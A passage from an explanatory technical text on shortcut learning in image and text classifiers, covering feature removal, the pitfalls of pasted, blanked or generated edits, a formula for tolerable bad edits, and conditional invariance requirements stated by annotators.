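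Ignoring a shortcut may help little when the shortcut is only moderately reliable. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) tested several remedies on altered handwritten digits, using test data that reversed the association between shortcut and label. The remedies produced no substantial gain until the shortcut matched the label in more than 85% of training examples. At 98%, the best methods improved AUC by about 25 to 30 points.

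Removing a feature can also lower accuracy even when the other features contain all its information. With few training examples, many weightings fit the data, and the spurious feature affects which one the model learns. In Khani and Liang's lipstick task, removing earrings as an input lowered overall accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. More data or the copying procedure can recover much of this loss. Neither can recover the 10 points lost in the sun-damage example, because the lesion does not contain the missing information.

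A lender, however, might ban the use of gender for reasons of fairness, even if it improved predictions everywhere, and knowingly accept the lower accuracy. The sun-damage calculation is no objection to such a ban, but proxies are still a problem because a model can infer gender from other inputs.

A ban on using certain features may also harm the people it is meant to protect. Khani and Liang removed words such as "gay" from the input of a classifier for toxic comments. Overall accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 89.0%, and the largest gap between identity terms in the share of toxic comments caught shrank from 70.1 points to 28.4. But accuracy on toxic comments that contained "gay" fell by 40 points. Some of this loss may reflect labels that Khani and Liang consider biased. Still, a platform should measure the effect on each group before deciding that the loss is acceptable.

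### Edits unlike real photographs

Even a well-chosen requirement can fail if the edits are unrealistic. Suppose pasted patches have hard edges and real ones cast a soft shadow. A model could diagnose from the lesion whenever the patch has hard edges, and predict "benign" whenever the patch casts a shadow. It would pass every test that pastes a patch beside a melanoma, but miss a melanoma photographed next to a real patch.

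Blanking out the marked region has a similar problem. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) argue in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that blacking out pixels can bias the tools people use to examine a model. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a case where a model seems to rely more on the pattern of blanked pixels than on the rest of the image. It adds that filling a region with any fixed value does not necessarily remove information, and suggests blurring the region or inpainting it with plausible content. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) trains a network to find and paint over small shortcuts, and reports no loss of performance on images without shortcuts.

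Jain and colleagues recommend transformers because they handle missing input more naturally. These networks process an image as a list of small squares, so one can leave some out instead of painting them black. However, the positions of the missing squares still reveal the shape of the mask, so leaving them out does not hide where the annotator marked.

Generated edits can look natural and still leave the shortcut in place. Alavi compared precise edits with edits that a text-guided image generator made and another model checked before training. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

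| Dataset | Ordinary training | Generated edits | Precise edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with watermarks | 66.5 | 78.9 | 98.0 |
| Waterbirds | 74.1 | 80.0 | 93.5 |
| UrbanCars | 20.0 | 72.0 | 94.1 |

The generator damaged the main object in at most 0.3% of cases, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background to the other type. Edits that fail to make this change would also distort a measurement of how much the model relies on the background. If changing the background type moves the prediction by 0.6, but only 30% of the edits change it and the rest have no effect on the prediction, the measured average is 0.18.

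An edit can also change the core features while keeping the old label. Alavi simulated this by replacing some birds with birds of the other class. When training randomised the background but not the watermark, 5% of such edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Bad edits make the bird a less reliable cue, so the model relies more on the watermark. In the linear model with equally common classes and one unmarked shortcut, the largest tolerable share of bad edits is

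$$\delta^*=\frac{p-\rho}{2p-1}$$

For $p=0.9$ and $\rho=0.8$, this is 12.5%. The formula's estimate of 10% for the bird photographs was too optimistic. After seeing the results, Alavi allowed for the unequal class sizes and got 3%.

An explicit penalty on output differences made bad edits more harmful, because requiring the same output for two different birds trains the model to ignore the bird. With both shortcuts randomised and 10% bad edits, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it.

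The best safeguard is to test on unedited photographs where the shortcut predicts the wrong label. Waterbirds contains some, but the ISIC collection has no melanomas with patches, so someone would have to photograph them.

### Stating the requirement more precisely

Annotators can express more than a list of irrelevant pixels. They can also state when the requirement applies, which changes it covers and how far the output may move:

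$$|f(x')-f(x)|\le\eta\qquad\text{for every }x\in A\text{ and }x'\in\mathcal R(x)$$

Here $A$ is the set of inputs to which the requirement applies. A strict mask is the case where $A$ contains every input and $\eta$ is zero.

A larger $\eta$ suits a feature that is informative but should not dominate the prediction. If changes in the surrounding skin are allowed to move the probability of malignancy by at most 0.1, they can raise it from 0.45 to 0.55 but not lower it from 0.9 to 0.7. Annotators can also limit the range of changes in $\mathcal R(x)$, for instance to brightness levels found in real clinics.

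Adding conditions to an invariance requirement helps when the marked words are usually irrelevant but sometimes matter. A film title normally doesn't indicate a reviewer's opinion, but Joshi and colleagues give the counterexample "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic". An annotator could require invariance to titles except in comparisons. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a classifier to separate words like "Spielberg", which merely correlate with good reviews, from words that express an opinion. Such a classifier could suggest words to mark, and a person could then write the exceptions.

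Concepts are more suitable than pixels when the shortcut covers the core features, as the colour cast did in the garment experiments. *MaskTune* (2022) gives facial attributes as an example of shortcuts on the object itself. An annotator can say "change the lighting and keep the lesion" without drawing a region, but someone still has to make the edit. Alavi's system suggests concepts by comparing captions of images the model gets wrong with captions of those it gets right. In a task about blond hair, it correctly identified gender as the shortcut, but training on the generated edits gave a worst-group accuracy of 42.8%, versus 44.8% for ordinary training.

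Annotators may therefore help more by checking edits than by drawing masks. In the bird experiment, checking 50 edits of each type was enough to reject the type that swapped the bird. This check raised worst-group accuracy from 85.6% to 98.2%. If all 50 edits in a random sample are valid, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 5.8% of that type are invalid. Lowering that limit to 1% would take a sample of about 300 edits, all valid.
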